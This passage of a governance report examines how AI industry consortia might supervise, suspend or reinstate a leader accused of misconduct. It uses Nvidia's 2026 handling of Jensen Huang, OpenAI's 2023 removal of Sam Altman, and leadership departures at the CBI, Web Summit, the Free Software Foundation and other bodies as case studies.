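The testing office would be an obvious candidate to supervise SAFA, but some members of SAFA's working group reportedly think the office lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. If they are right, the office would depend on the companies for information and might learn of a leader's misconduct only if the companies chose to report it.

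Industry experience does not always make a supervisor timid, though. Donaldson had chaired the New York Stock Exchange in the early 1990s, and he still challenged Grasso's pay within days of the announcement. Knowing how the exchange worked may have helped him do so.

Some remedies are familiar from FINRA and ARIA. Public members can outnumber industry members on the self-regulator's board, and officials can face a waiting period before joining a company they have overseen. A compulsory levy on all large developers would be safer than voluntary fees, because a company under investigation could not stop paying. Having a second outsider watch the first also helps. In Clifford's case, Parliament questioned a conflict of interest that the responsible department had accepted.

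Until a government is willing to supervise SAFA, its founders could set up a weaker form of supervision by contract. They could appoint a panel of three retired judges or regulators with no ties to any member, and give it the power to investigate the chair and chief executive. Every member would agree in advance to carry out the panel's decisions, including any order that a company replace its director. Lawyers would need to check how far the law of the state of incorporation allows outsiders to bind a board this way. Members would also have to give up the power to abolish the panel while a case was open, because otherwise a majority could do so to protect the leader.

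## The case for keeping the leader, and two dismissals that were reversed

A panel with power over a consortium's leader might investigate and decide that the leader should stay, and members may have good reasons to want that. The fullest recent case for keeping a leader came from people who wanted Jensen Huang back as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026, after he resigned over reports about his personal relationships. He returned eleven days later. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back five days later. Nvidia and OpenAI are companies, not consortia. Their boards had a clear legal power to remove a leader, which many consortium members lack, yet neither departure lasted.

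### Reasons to keep a leader

A consortium's chair has to get competitors to agree on things like safety tests, and an extramarital affair has no obvious bearing on how well they do that. *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets wrong* (George et al., 2026), which opposes Huang's return, quotes a defender who thought the affairs called only for "a reprimand from the board". Members who punished every private embarrassment would lose good leaders for reasons that don't matter to the governments and companies relying on the consortium's work.

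Early allegations can also be wrong, and a dismissal is hard to undo. A petition for Huang's return demanded "due process, not mob justice". Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital invests in Nvidia, said on 16 November that political pressure should not force a board to act before it knew what had happened, according to NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). This argument is stronger in a consortium because the leader's competitors sit on the board. If a damaging news story were enough to remove a chair, a rival could leak a complaint and then vote on the removal.

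Some leaders are also hard to replace. In *The downfall of Jensen Huang, AI's $5.7 trillion man* (Kahn, 2026), Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, says Nvidia could become "just another chip company" without Huang's willingness to make big bets. President Trump put it more bluntly: "We have to protect our geniuses." A consortium chair is more likely to be valuable for their relationships. If engineers at five competing companies report weaknesses to one another because they trust the chair, a successor would have to earn their trust.

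George and his co-authors had supported some comebacks, including Altman's return to OpenAI and Steve Jobs's return to Apple. But they argued that a chief executive's relationship with a subordinate is a workplace matter, because it compromises the subordinate and makes colleagues suspect favouritism. Nvidia's code of conduct lists personal relationships as a possible conflict of interest, and the boards of McDonald's, Intel and Nestlé had removed chief executives over relationships with employees. The article put even more weight on Nvidia's compliance with US limits on selling advanced chips to China.

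Private conduct can also matter because others might exploit it. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, called on Huang to step down because of the potential for extortion, according to International Business Times' *Why Did Jensen Huang Resign So Fast*. Huang had a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US officials suspected her of working with Chinese intelligence, which China denied. A relationship with a major customer's executive is itself a conflict of interest, so a board could act on it without determining whether that suspicion was correct.

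Critics also doubted that Nvidia needed Huang as much as his supporters thought. Francine McKenna, a corporate governance journalist, told Kahn that the company could survive without his "cult of personality". If an organisation can't manage without one person, its board probably shares the blame. King (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang Ousted by Board in Move That Roils AI Economy*, pointed out that Nvidia had long lacked a clear succession plan.

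The appeal to due process seems right, but it supports a proper investigation more than leaving the leader in charge during one. Section 30 of Nvidia's bylaws lets the board delegate any officer's powers or duties to another officer. The board could have given Huang's work to the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, until the investigators reported, without dismissing him or deciding whether the allegations were true.

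### Nvidia in November 2026

On 5 November, three Republican House committee chairmen asked Huang for a closed-door briefing on his reported dealings with the former Megaspeed executive. According to Outlook India, Singapore's government had said on 31 October that it had not investigated her over alleged intelligence links, though its investigations into Megaspeed were continuing.

On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia's board announced that independent directors would investigate reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted Huang. The board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's confidential information, and expressed confidence in Huang and his team. The same day, Huang told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife.

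Two days later the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to investigate. By then the board had publicly backed Huang. It could have announced the inquiry without taking a position on him.

On 11 November the *New York Times* reported that Huang had also had a relationship with a senior Nvidia executive who reported to him. Reuters, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the board met that night to decide whether to remove him. On 12 November Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director. Kress became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the first chair in the board's history. The company gave no reason.

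News organisations disagreed about how to describe Huang's departure. King reported for Bloomberg that the board had "ousted" him, but also called it a resignation. Nvidia's regulatory filing dated the board's acceptance of the resignation to Wednesday night and described no disagreement. Nvidia disclosed no vote on removing him, and there are no public minutes. Huang probably formally resigned because he expected the board to dismiss him otherwise, but only the people at the meeting know whether anyone gave him an ultimatum.

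On 17 November Huang said he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. He said he had made serious mistakes in his personal life and would cooperate with the investigation. Hours later Jones told investors that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after disclosing personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct and cultural norms. Jones said the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. It had hired the search firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a successor, according to PTI's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan*. NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang's Exit* reported that Jones would not take questions about the resignation or the inquiry.

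By then the petition had almost 200,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's and about 10,000 from people who said they worked at Nvidia. The same day, Kress told CNBC that the board had decided not to bring Huang back.

Trump's support for Huang became more insistent over the following days. On Friday 20 November he said that Huang should "make a big apology and go back", according to Outlook India's *'He's A National Treasure'*. The Business Times' *Trump says Huang excited about his 'second term' at Nvidia* reported that Trump also enlisted Vice-President JD Vance to appeal personally to the board. The directors voted unanimously on Sunday 22 November to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and director, and announced the decision the next morning.

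Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO following unanimous vote by company board* quotes the board's two main reasons for reinstating Huang. After meeting him, the directors were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead NVIDIA". Information from senior levels of the US government had also made them confident that his return posed no national security risk.

Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to Nvidia's directors "directly and indirectly" and given them the security assurance they wanted, but the Justice Department had not publicly confirmed his account of its position, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says Administration Gave Nvidia Board 'Assurance' On National Security*. Huang later denied that the president had pressured the board. Trump, however, said the directors were easy to convince once the share price fell, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe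 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

Several safeguards accompanied Huang's return, but none penalised him personally. Jones stayed on as chair, the outside investigation continued, and Nvidia said it was recruiting a chief compliance officer who would report to a board committee, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*. A committee of independent directors, which Jones had already announced on 17 November, would oversee national security and export controls.

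The board also reinstated Huang before its investigators had reported. Their inquiry may not cover the conduct that Jones gave as the reason for Huang's departure. Observer's *Why Nvidia's Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) found that Nvidia had described an investigation into possible foreign targeting without saying whether it included the reported relationship with a subordinate. Directors may have looked into the relationship privately, but shareholders had no public finding to explain why conduct that ended Huang's job on 12 November no longer disqualified him ten days later.

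### Huang's testimony to Congress

On 1 December, Huang answered questions under oath from leaders of two House committees for nearly twelve hours. He said he did not believe his relationship with the Megaspeed executive had compromised national security. On 3 December, he told a Senate committee that he had also had an affair with a senior Nvidia executive and had not volunteered either relationship to the board, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. He said he did not believe he had given the Megaspeed executive sensitive information. No public finding has established that she was a spy or that Huang broke export law.

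The hearings raised doubts about both of the board's grounds for reinstating Huang. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that, according to lawmakers, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had contradicted Huang in closed-door testimony. That bears on Huang's candour, though the public can't judge how serious the contradiction was without the transcripts. AP's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers* reported that, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang had testified that federal investigators had not questioned anyone at Nvidia. The security assurance looks weaker if nobody had interviewed Huang or his colleagues, though the government may have had other sources.

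Nvidia said after the Senate hearing that Huang's testimony had reaffirmed its commitment to national security and export compliance. As of 5 December, he was still chief executive and the internal investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* reported that Nvidia had made its compliance chief report partly to Huang. The article quoted John Busenbark, a business professor at Notre Dame, who thought the board would most likely dismiss Huang, although doing so would repudiate its decision from days earlier.

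### Six of eleven directors

Nvidia's rules made it fairly easy to remove Huang as chief executive. Under section 32 of its bylaws (Nvidia, 2024), a majority of the directors in office can remove any officer "with or without cause". The board therefore did not have to prove misconduct or wait for the investigation. It had eleven directors, so it needed six votes. Any two directors could call a special meeting on 24 hours' notice. Huang owned about 3.5% of the company and had no shares with extra votes, so he could not outvote the board as some founders can.

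Section 32 counts directors in office, so if Huang had stood aside, six of the other ten would still have had to vote against him.

The board could not have removed Huang as a director, because Section 21 leaves that to shareholders. They need a majority of the voting power of all outstanding shares to remove a director for cause, and two-thirds to remove one without cause. The board could have dismissed Huang as chief executive on Wednesday night, but he could have stayed on as a director by refusing to resign.

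Nvidia's shareholders have tried to remove such high thresholds. In June 2025 they voted on a proposal to strip every supermajority rule from the company's certificate of incorporation. According to Nvidia (2025), the proposal received about 16 billion votes for and 0.15 billion against, or 99% in favour. It failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of all outstanding shares, so unvoted shares had the same effect as votes against. A similar request passed in June 2026 with 14.6 billion votes for and 2.2 billion against, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board*, but it did not bind the board.

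Returning Huang to the board was much easier than removing him would have been. Section 19 lets a majority of the directors in office fill a vacancy, so six of the ten who remained after he resigned could reappoint him without asking shareholders, although they could not have removed him. Consortium bylaws have the same imbalance if the board fills its own vacancies but only members can remove directors.

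Under section 31 of the bylaws, an officer's resignation normally takes effect when the company receives it, whether or not anyone accepts it. If a director resigns without specifying a date, the board chooses when the resignation takes effect. The unanimous vote that Jones described was to accept Huang's resignation, not to dismiss him. It may have mattered for his board seat but been a formality for his job.

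### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board did use its power of dismissal. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled the company that employed the staff and took investors' money. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no vote on the board. Four of the six directors agreed to dismiss Altman. The other two were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the chairman.

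OpenAI's directors announced Sam Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with them (Mathur, 2026, *When founders lose control*). They gave no examples. Greg Brockman was removed as chair and resigned from the company the same day.

Microsoft offered Altman a job leading a new AI research team if he did not return to OpenAI. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors behind the dismissal, also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

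On 22 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he agreed to an outside investigation.

The law firm WilmerHale finished that investigation in March 2024, and OpenAI published only a summary. According to the summary, the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors. The firm found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman said he should have handled a dispute with one former director with more grace. He rejoined the board that month and was still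 chief executive in November 2026.

The review gives some support to investigating a leader before dismissing him. If the directors had documented specific instances of dishonesty and raised them with Altman, employees might have had something to weigh against their loyalty to him. But the new board, which took office as part of the deal that brought him back, commissioned the review. Readers without the full report can't tell how strong the original complaints were.

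### Who could reverse the decision

Neither board lacked the votes to part with its leader. In both cases, though, people without a vote controlled something that the company needed.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the nonprofit's board | A majority of directors in office |
| How he left | The board dismissed him | He resigned as the board considered removing him |
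| Reason given | Lack of candour, without examples | None at first; after five days, conduct contrary to company standards |
| Main pressure for his return | Nearly all the staff, with jobs on offer at Microsoft | The president, investors and a public petition |
| Time away | Five days | Eleven days |
| Directors afterwards | Mostly new | The same ones who had accepted his resignation |

OpenAI's employees had the most direct leverage. The company's main assets were their knowledge and the models they had built, and Microsoft could supply the computing power for them to continue the work elsewhere. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would have fallen through if the company had collapsed. Loyalty to Altman was probably a major reason for the letter, but not the only one.

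Nvidia faced less risk of losing its staff. Kahn put its workforce at 42,000, so the 10,000 or so people who signed the petition as employees were about a quarter of it, compared with more than 90% at OpenAI. They asked for Huang's return, but there are no reports that they threatened to leave together. The business was not in immediate trouble either. Kahn reported that Nvidia had sold all the chips it could supply through the next year, and Kress told analysts on 17 November that it was "business as usual". Full order books are weak evidence that Nvidia would keep its lead for five years without Huang, but they suggest that the directors had time to finish their inquiry.

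Nvidia's shares fell about 24% during the scandal and rose about 31% on the day the company announced Huang's return, which almost exactly reversed the fall. They then lost more than 9.5% in two days. Some of the recovery may have reflected relief that the uncertainty was over, or that the president was pleased, so it does not measure Huang's value as a manager.

The federal government also decides which advanced chips Nvidia may export, and it was investigating Megaspeed, so the directors had reasons to care what Trump wanted even if he never threatened them. Gerstner had warned against letting political pressure force the board to act, and his warning also applies to pressure to reinstate a leader. An opinion column in Mint argued that Nvidia's directors had lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's did after Altman's dismissal.

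### How far a consortium resembles these companies

A consortium has no share price from which to estimate each day what the leader's absence is costing, and its staff have no equity to lose if it fails. Most consortium chairs have another job, so a chair who steps down usually keeps their salary and career. That makes dismissal less drastic than it was for Huang or Altman, and a deputy from another company can usually run the meetings in the meantime.

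The benefits of keeping a leader also go to different people in a consortium than in a company. Nvidia's shareholders gained when Huang returned, and they bear the risk that he was the wrong choice. If he had chaired a consortium of Nvidia and five other companies, those five would have shared the damage to its reputation but not the rise in Nvidia's value, so they should want stronger evidence than Nvidia's shareholders did that he was worth keeping.

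Some members might have business reasons to protect him. By the end of July 2026 Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI model companies, according to Kahn, and it had pledged guarantees valued at $105 billion to OpenAI for a single facility in Ohio. A company that depends on Nvidia for chips or financing could hardly judge Nvidia's chief executive impartially. A recusal rule should therefore cover both the leader's employer and companies that rely heavily on it for money or supplies.

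Like OpenAI, consortia depend on people who can leave, since a company can respond to a vote against its executive by reassigning the engineers it lends. According to the WilmerHale summary, OpenAI's directors did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company. Consortium members could avoid that mistake by working out beforehand what the leader's company supplies and who else could supply it for six months. If nobody could, they might do better to negotiate the leader's temporary withdrawal than to force a vote and reverse it within a week.

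OpenAI's directors made a serious accusation without giving examples, and Nvidia's directors gave no reason until five days after the resignation. So both leaders' supporters had time to present the departure as an injustice before most people knew the grounds for it. A consortium could announce on the first day that the leader has stepped aside during an investigation, who is conducting it and when it should end. The board would not have to vouch for the leader, as Nvidia's directors did on 8 November, or declare the leader guilty.

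The bylaws could also require that a leader who is dismissed, or who resigns or steps aside during an inquiry, cannot return until an investigator has reported to directors who have no conflict of interest. Reinstatement could require at least as large a majority as removal. At OpenAI, such a rule would have prevented Sam Altman's reinstatement on 22 November 2023, however many people had signed the petition. His supporters would reasonably object that a slow inquiry could punish an innocent leader, so the rule would need a deadline.

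The companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance had no vote on Huang's departure or his return. But without deciding whether the allegations were true, they could have asked Nvidia to have someone else represent it in the alliance until its investigation was over.

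## Whether departures and lost funding changed who led

No company is known to have left the Open Secure AI Alliance over Huang's conduct, but other organisations have lost members, sponsors or funding while their leaders were under attack. Hirschman thought exit could discipline leaders. If it does, the departures should come before the leader goes, and the leader should not return. Six fairly well-documented cases give that idea only limited support. Web Summit is the only one in which backers clearly left before the leader did, and he returned within six months.

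### The CBI dismissed its leader before the walkout

The Confederation of British Industry (CBI) lobbies the UK government on behalf of companies and trade associations. In early March 2023 its board hired an employment law firm, Fox Williams, to investigate complaints about the director-general, Tony Danker, who agreed to step aside in the meantime. The Guardian reported that one employee considered his contact with her to be sexual harassment. It then published allegations from more than a dozen women that senior people at the CBI other than Danker had committed sexual misconduct against them. One of the women alleged a rape at a staff party.

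The board dismissed Danker on 11 April. CBI (2023) said that he was not the subject of the newer allegations, but that the board had decided his own conduct fell short of what it expected of a director-general. The board also suspended three other employees and named Rain Newton-Smith, the CBI's former chief economist, as his successor.

Danker gave his side eight days later, apologising for making some staff "very uncomfortable" but denying misconduct, physical contact or sexual language (Forrest, 2023, *Sacked CBI boss Tony Danker*). He said his dismissal letter gave four reasons: holding a private karaoke party for 15 people, looking at staff members' Instagram accounts, sending staff messages unrelated to work, and inviting junior employees to meals or one-to-one meetings. He called himself the "fall guy" because the public now connected him with alleged crimes from before his time. Brian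 McBride, the CBI's president, replied that the board had "lost trust and confidence" in him and had strong legal grounds, according to LBC.

The board had some reason to fear departures before it acted. By 11 April the Treasury had stopped dealing with the CBI and the brewer Adnams was discussing whether to leave, according to City A.M.'s *CBI boss Tony Danker ‘dismissed with immediate effect’*. But no large company publicly resigned until the insurer Aviva did on 21 April, the day the Guardian published a second woman's allegation of rape. Insurance Journal's *Major UK Companies Abandon CBI Following Second Rape Claim* (2023) reported that BT, NatWest and John Lewis left the same day. BMW, Jaguar Land Rover, Mastercard and Vodafone also resigned.

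Danker's dismissal did not stop these companies from leaving because they had lost faith in the whole organisation. Virgin Media O2 objected to how the CBI had handled the allegations, and NatWest no longer believed the CBI could speak for British business, according to Cyprus Mail's *More companies quit CBI as crisis at UK lobby group deepens* (2023). The CBI suspended its activities until June and promised its members a vote.

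### A 93% vote on a low turnout

On 6 June the CBI asked members whether its changes and commitments "give you the confidence you need to support the CBI". CBI (2023) reported 371 votes, 93% of them in favour, with 23 abstentions. Trade associations, small companies and the largest corporations had one vote each.

A week later Newton-Smith told MPs that the CBI had 1,200 direct members and more than 120 trade associations, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Turnout was therefore about 28%, and roughly a quarter of the members had voted yes. One MP on the committee called 93% "a fantastic turnout", but that figure was the share of votes in favour. Newton-Smith would not say how many members had left.

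Companies that had resigned could not vote, but those that had only paused their membership could. Another MP, Ian Lavery, suggested that this had raised the percentage in favour. It probably had, but not by enough to change the result. Rupert Soames, who later became president, said that 270 members had resigned or paused, according to Eastern Eye. If all 270 had voted no, on top of the votes cast, about 54% would still have been in favour. The figure would be higher if some of the paused members had in fact voted.

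Still, 54% would have been a much weaker mandate to present to ministers who were refusing to meet the CBI. The angriest members made the vote look better for the CBI by leaving in protest.

The members who stayed also got something in return. In a joint statement carried in ABPI's *CBI extraordinary general meeting outcome* (2023), a group of trade associations backed the CBI's plan on the condition that it gave trade bodies a place in its governance. They also promised to hold the board to "tighter scrutiny". Microsoft and Siemens led the campaign for a yes vote, according to Grant's *The Crisis at the CBI*. Danker had been gone for eight weeks by the vote, so members were not deciding whether to keep him.

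### What the departures cost the CBI, and when

The departures had their greatest effect on income a year later. The CBI's subscription income fell only 12% in the first year, from about £23.5 million in 2022 to £20.6 million in 2023. It then fell to £12.3 million in 2024, according to the CBI's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024*, a loss of nearly half in two years. Many companies left only when their subscriptions came up for renewal, and those that resigned in the spring of 2023 had often already paid for part of the year.

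Grant said the CBI had lost about 30% of its members, with larger firms more likely to leave. If those departures account for the whole fall in subscription income, the average company that left had been paying about twice as much as the average one that stayed. This estimate is rough because the CBI also raised its fees by 5% a year and some members joined or returned.

The CBI lost £8.3 million in 2023, used up its cash reserves and had to borrow from a group of banks. Its legal and professional costs rose by £2.9 million that year, so part of the financial damage came from the scandal itself rather than from the departures.

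Much of the harm fell on the CBI's staff, who seem to have lost around a hundred jobs between 2022 and 2024, most of them after Danker had left. The CBI's annual reports don't make the number obvious, but they do give its carbon emissions in total and per full-time employee. Dividing the total by the per-employee figure gives about 265 employees in 2022, 239 in 2023 and 164 in 2024.

### Whether the change at the CBI lasted

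The change of chief executive lasted. Newton-Smith was still in the post in August 2026, according to the CBI. Some of the 2023 reforms were also still in place, including having a senior executive responsible for staff conduct. The value of the CBI's memberships rose by a third between April 2024 and September 2025, though from a very low base. By early 2025 it had won back £3.7 million of subscriptions, about a third of the yearly sum it had lost.

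The members' departures may have done more to change the board. McBride, who faced none of these allegations, said in 2023 that he would step down early, and Soames replaced him as chair in February 2024. McBride stayed on as a director until that autumn. By then every non-executive director who had been on the board when the scandal broke had left, although two had gone in April 2023 to take other jobs. Turnover this complete is unusual. The loss of so many large members, the government's refusal to engage and weeks of bad press probably all contributed, but the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

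Members could have removed McBride. All the CBI's directors stand for re-election every year, and he stood in December 2023. The CBI's *Annual General Meeting Minutes* (2023) record only 29 ballots, with 81.5% in favour of him, which fits 22 votes to five with two abstentions. If a simple majority was enough, eighteen more votes against him would have defeated him, and far more companies than that had resigned in the spring. They may not have wanted to remove a president who was leaving anyway. But the votes they gave up by resigning would have carried a lot of weight at the CBI. Turnout has stayed low since, with 27 ballots in 2024 and 67 in 2025.

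### Web Summit's sponsors and a majority owner

Web Summit runs a large technology conference in Lisbon. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel and Israel responded, its chief executive, Paddy Cosgrave, wrote on X that "war crimes are war crimes even when committed by allies". He apologised a few days later for the timing and content of his remarks. Google, Meta, Amazon, Intel, Siemens, Stripe and many venture capital firms still pulled out of the conference, according to Thomson (2023), in *Web Summit chief who indirectly accused Israel of ‘war crimes’*.

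Cosgrave resigned on 21 October, about a week after his post, saying that his personal comments had become a distraction. This is the best evidence among the six cases that departures can push a leader out. Days earlier he had indicated that he would stay, and had told employees that the company had enough money for at least two years, according to an Irish newspaper report that Thomson cites. No regulator or court was involved, and the company had no independent board that might have dismissed him. He most plausibly changed his mind because of the growing list of companies that weren't coming.

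If his account of the finances was right, the immediate problem was the loss of speakers and exhibitors whom other people were paying to meet, rather than the loss of income. The conference was due to open on 13 November, which left only three weeks to replace them. More than 70,000 people came, about as many as the year before.

Katherine Maher, who had run the foundation behind Wikipedia, replaced Cosgrave but soon left to head the US broadcaster NPR, and he returned as chief executive in April 2024. The sponsors had persuaded him to step down, but they had no power over his shares. He had owned about four-fifths of the company throughout, so he didn't need anyone's permission to return.

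A conference differs from a consortium because its sponsors are customers, who can skip one year and buy a stand the next. They lose no board seat or say over a technical standard by leaving, so withdrawing is much easier for them than for members of the Frontier Model Forum, who must commit to three years of funding. The complaint was also about a political opinion, and a consortium might reasonably decide that its leader's opinions on a war are not its concern.

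The comparison fits a convening firm better. The head of such a firm, like Cosgrave, holds a position that the other participants don't control. Those participants may be able to embarrass the person into stepping back for a while, particularly just before a launch or summit, but the person can return once the pressure eases.

### The Free Software Foundation kept Richard Stallman

The Free Software Foundation is a US charity that campaigns for software that anyone may run, study, change and share. Richard Stallman founded it in 1985 and led it until September 2019, when he resigned as president and director. He had written emails defending a late colleague, Marvin Minsky, against an allegation connected with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Stallman said people had misunderstood and mischaracterised his remarks.

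On 21 March 2021 Stallman announced that he was back on the Free Software Foundation's board. An open letter accused him of misogyny, among other things, and called for the entire board to resign. About 3,000 people signed it, as did organisations including Mozilla and the Tor Project, which makes privacy software. Within days Red Hat, a large open-source software company, suspended all funding of the foundation and said many Red Hat contributors no longer planned to take part in the foundation's events. The foundation's European sister organisation said it could not work with any body in which Stallman had a leading role.

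The board kept Stallman as a director. On 12 April it said it had missed his wisdom and conceded that it had handled the announcement badly. The same day, Stallman accepted that he had been tone-deaf in 2019 but maintained he had been right to defend Minsky. He was still a director in 2025 but had not regained the presidency.

Red Hat's money gave it little leverage because the foundation gets most of its income from individuals' donations and membership fees, and only a small part from companies. Many of those individuals admired Stallman, the founder of their movement. A letter supporting him collected more signatures than the one against him. The developers of Debian, a widely used free operating system, voted to make no statement on the matter. A board has little reason to fear losing a corporate donor if its other donors agree with what it has done.

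The foundation's paying members also could not vote for its directors, so they could not have removed Stallman at an annual meeting. Some of the most influential people inside the organisation left instead. One director, Kat Walsh, resigned within days of his return, and the executive director and two other senior managers announced that they were leaving. Their reasons may have varied, but if any of them opposed his return, their departure left the board with fewer critics, which is the effect that worried Hirschman.

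The episode did lead to one lasting reform, a board seat for a director chosen by the staff. It may also have weakened the foundation's ties to its own software. In June 2021 the maintainers of GCC, a compiler the foundation had sponsored for decades, stopped requiring contributors to sign over their copyright to the foundation. They did not give Stallman's return as the reason, and some developers had disliked the requirement for years.

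### The Alan Turing Institute and its main funder

At the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, the leader left after a threat to withdraw its funding. The institute is a charity that depends heavily on public money, and the government had allocated it £100 million of core funding in 2024.

Staff objected first. At the end of 2024, 93 of them signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership team, according to the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*. The letter had no legal force. The chief executive, Jean Innes, stayed, and nobody lost their job over it for more than eight months.

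In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute demanding that it focus on defence and national security, and suggested that its longer-term funding could depend on this. He also wanted an executive team with "a relevant background and sector knowledge", according to The Independent's *Chief of UK’s leading AI institute resigns after staff unrest*. This was a fairly open request for different leaders. In August, staff complained to the Charity Commission about the institute's governance and culture, and warned that the institute might collapse if the government withdrew its funding.

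Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, about two months after Kyle's letter. She said the institute was completing its reorganisation and the time was right for new leadership. The chair, Doug Gurr, thanked her for a major contribution. Staff behind the complaint told the BBC that her departure was a "first step" and called for further changes to the board and the executive.

The timing suggests that the threat mattered more than the staff letter. However, the funders were not punishing misconduct. Kyle's published complaint was about the institute's priorities, and nobody had made a public finding against Innes. The staff wanted leaders they could trust, while the minister wanted leaders who knew about defence, and both demands happened to count against Innes. A new chief executive with a defence background might satisfy Kyle without addressing the staff's complaints.

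The case also shows how much financial pressure depends on having a single large funder. Kyle did not need to persuade anyone else to withhold money, so he avoided the problem that holds back consortium members, who wait for one another to act. The Partnership on AI would be harder to pressure this way because it has a mix of corporate and philanthropic funders. A consortium that gets most of its money from the firm that convened it would be easier to pressure, but that firm may also employ the leader.

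### Access Now's resignation from the Partnership on AI

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it argued that civil society groups had less and less of a role and that the Partnership had not changed how its member companies behaved, according to VentureBeat (2020). Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that allow mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership ever to support one. It did not complain about the behaviour of Terah Lyons, who ran the Partnership.

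Lyons replied that it takes time to change an industry, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said it had already influenced some decisions inside member companies, but declined to name the companies. She expected more results over the following year.

Little can be traced to Access Now's resignation. Rebecca Finlay had replaced Lyons by the end of 2021, but no public evidence links the change to that departure. The Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofits, so it could lose one without much effect on its work or budget.

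The outcome might have been different if other groups had left too. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were all members at the time, and all had led or supported bans on facial recognition. The Partnership's main claim to credibility is that it isn't just a club of technology companies, and that claim would have been hard to maintain if its best-known rights groups had left together.

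The companies made one concession on facial recognition that year. In June 2020, during mass street protests, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would pause sales of the technology to US police. Access Now left four months later, so its departure can't have caused the pause. The Partnership can't take much credit either, because it took no position on whether the technology should be used.

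### Departures from the Coalition for Health AI

Two federal officials, Micky Tripathi and Troy Tazbaz, left the board of the Coalition for Health AI in July 2024, but not in protest. The coalition is a US nonprofit in which hospitals, technology companies and advocacy groups write guidance on medical AI, and both men had been nonvoting board members. Tripathi had just taken a new post overseeing AI across the health department, and said that sitting on the board could create conflicts of interest. He told Fierce Healthcare that his departure was no reflection on the coalition. The Food and Drug Administration, where Tazbaz worked, said it no longer needed to be involved at that level.

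A letter from Republican lawmakers may also have contributed to the resignations. Three weeks earlier, they had written to the agency to criticise its role in the coalition, whose members included Google and Microsoft. If the letter did prompt the resignations, the officials were responding to Congress rather than judging Brian Anderson, the coalition's chief executive.

A second round of departures followed criticism from the new administration. In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration, Marty Makary, accused the coalition in a newspaper article of trying to become a "quasi-regulatory" body with ties to the Biden administration. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called it a "cartel". Microsoft and Amazon, both founding members, then left, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with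 scrapped AI labs*. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft gave up his board seat.

The order of events suggests that the two companies wanted to avoid a quarrel with the government. If so, they left because the coalition had made enemies, and their departure is not evidence either way about whether Anderson had done anything wrong. A consortium that always replaced its leader when large companies left would in effect let a hostile official force leaders out.

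Anderson was still chief executive in February 2026. He said no healthcare provider had left since the attack and several had joined, including Emory and the University of Texas. This is his own account, but it fits the coalition's funding. Its founding health systems, among them Mayo Clinic and Stanford, had pledged $1.25 million, so it did not depend on technology companies alone. O'Neill, meanwhile, was reportedly about to leave his job.

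The attack and the departures seem to have changed how Anderson treated the members who remained. An executive who had worked closely with the coalition told Fierce Healthcare that its leaders communicated better with members afterwards and paid more attention to what they needed. The executive doubted that the coalition would win back the trust of those who had left. The departures can't explain the coalition's biggest change of direction, because it had dropped its plan for a national network of laboratories to test medical AI earlier, in the first half of 2025.

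### Reading the six cases together

| Case | What prompted it | Who left or withheld money | Size of the loss | What happened to the leader | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
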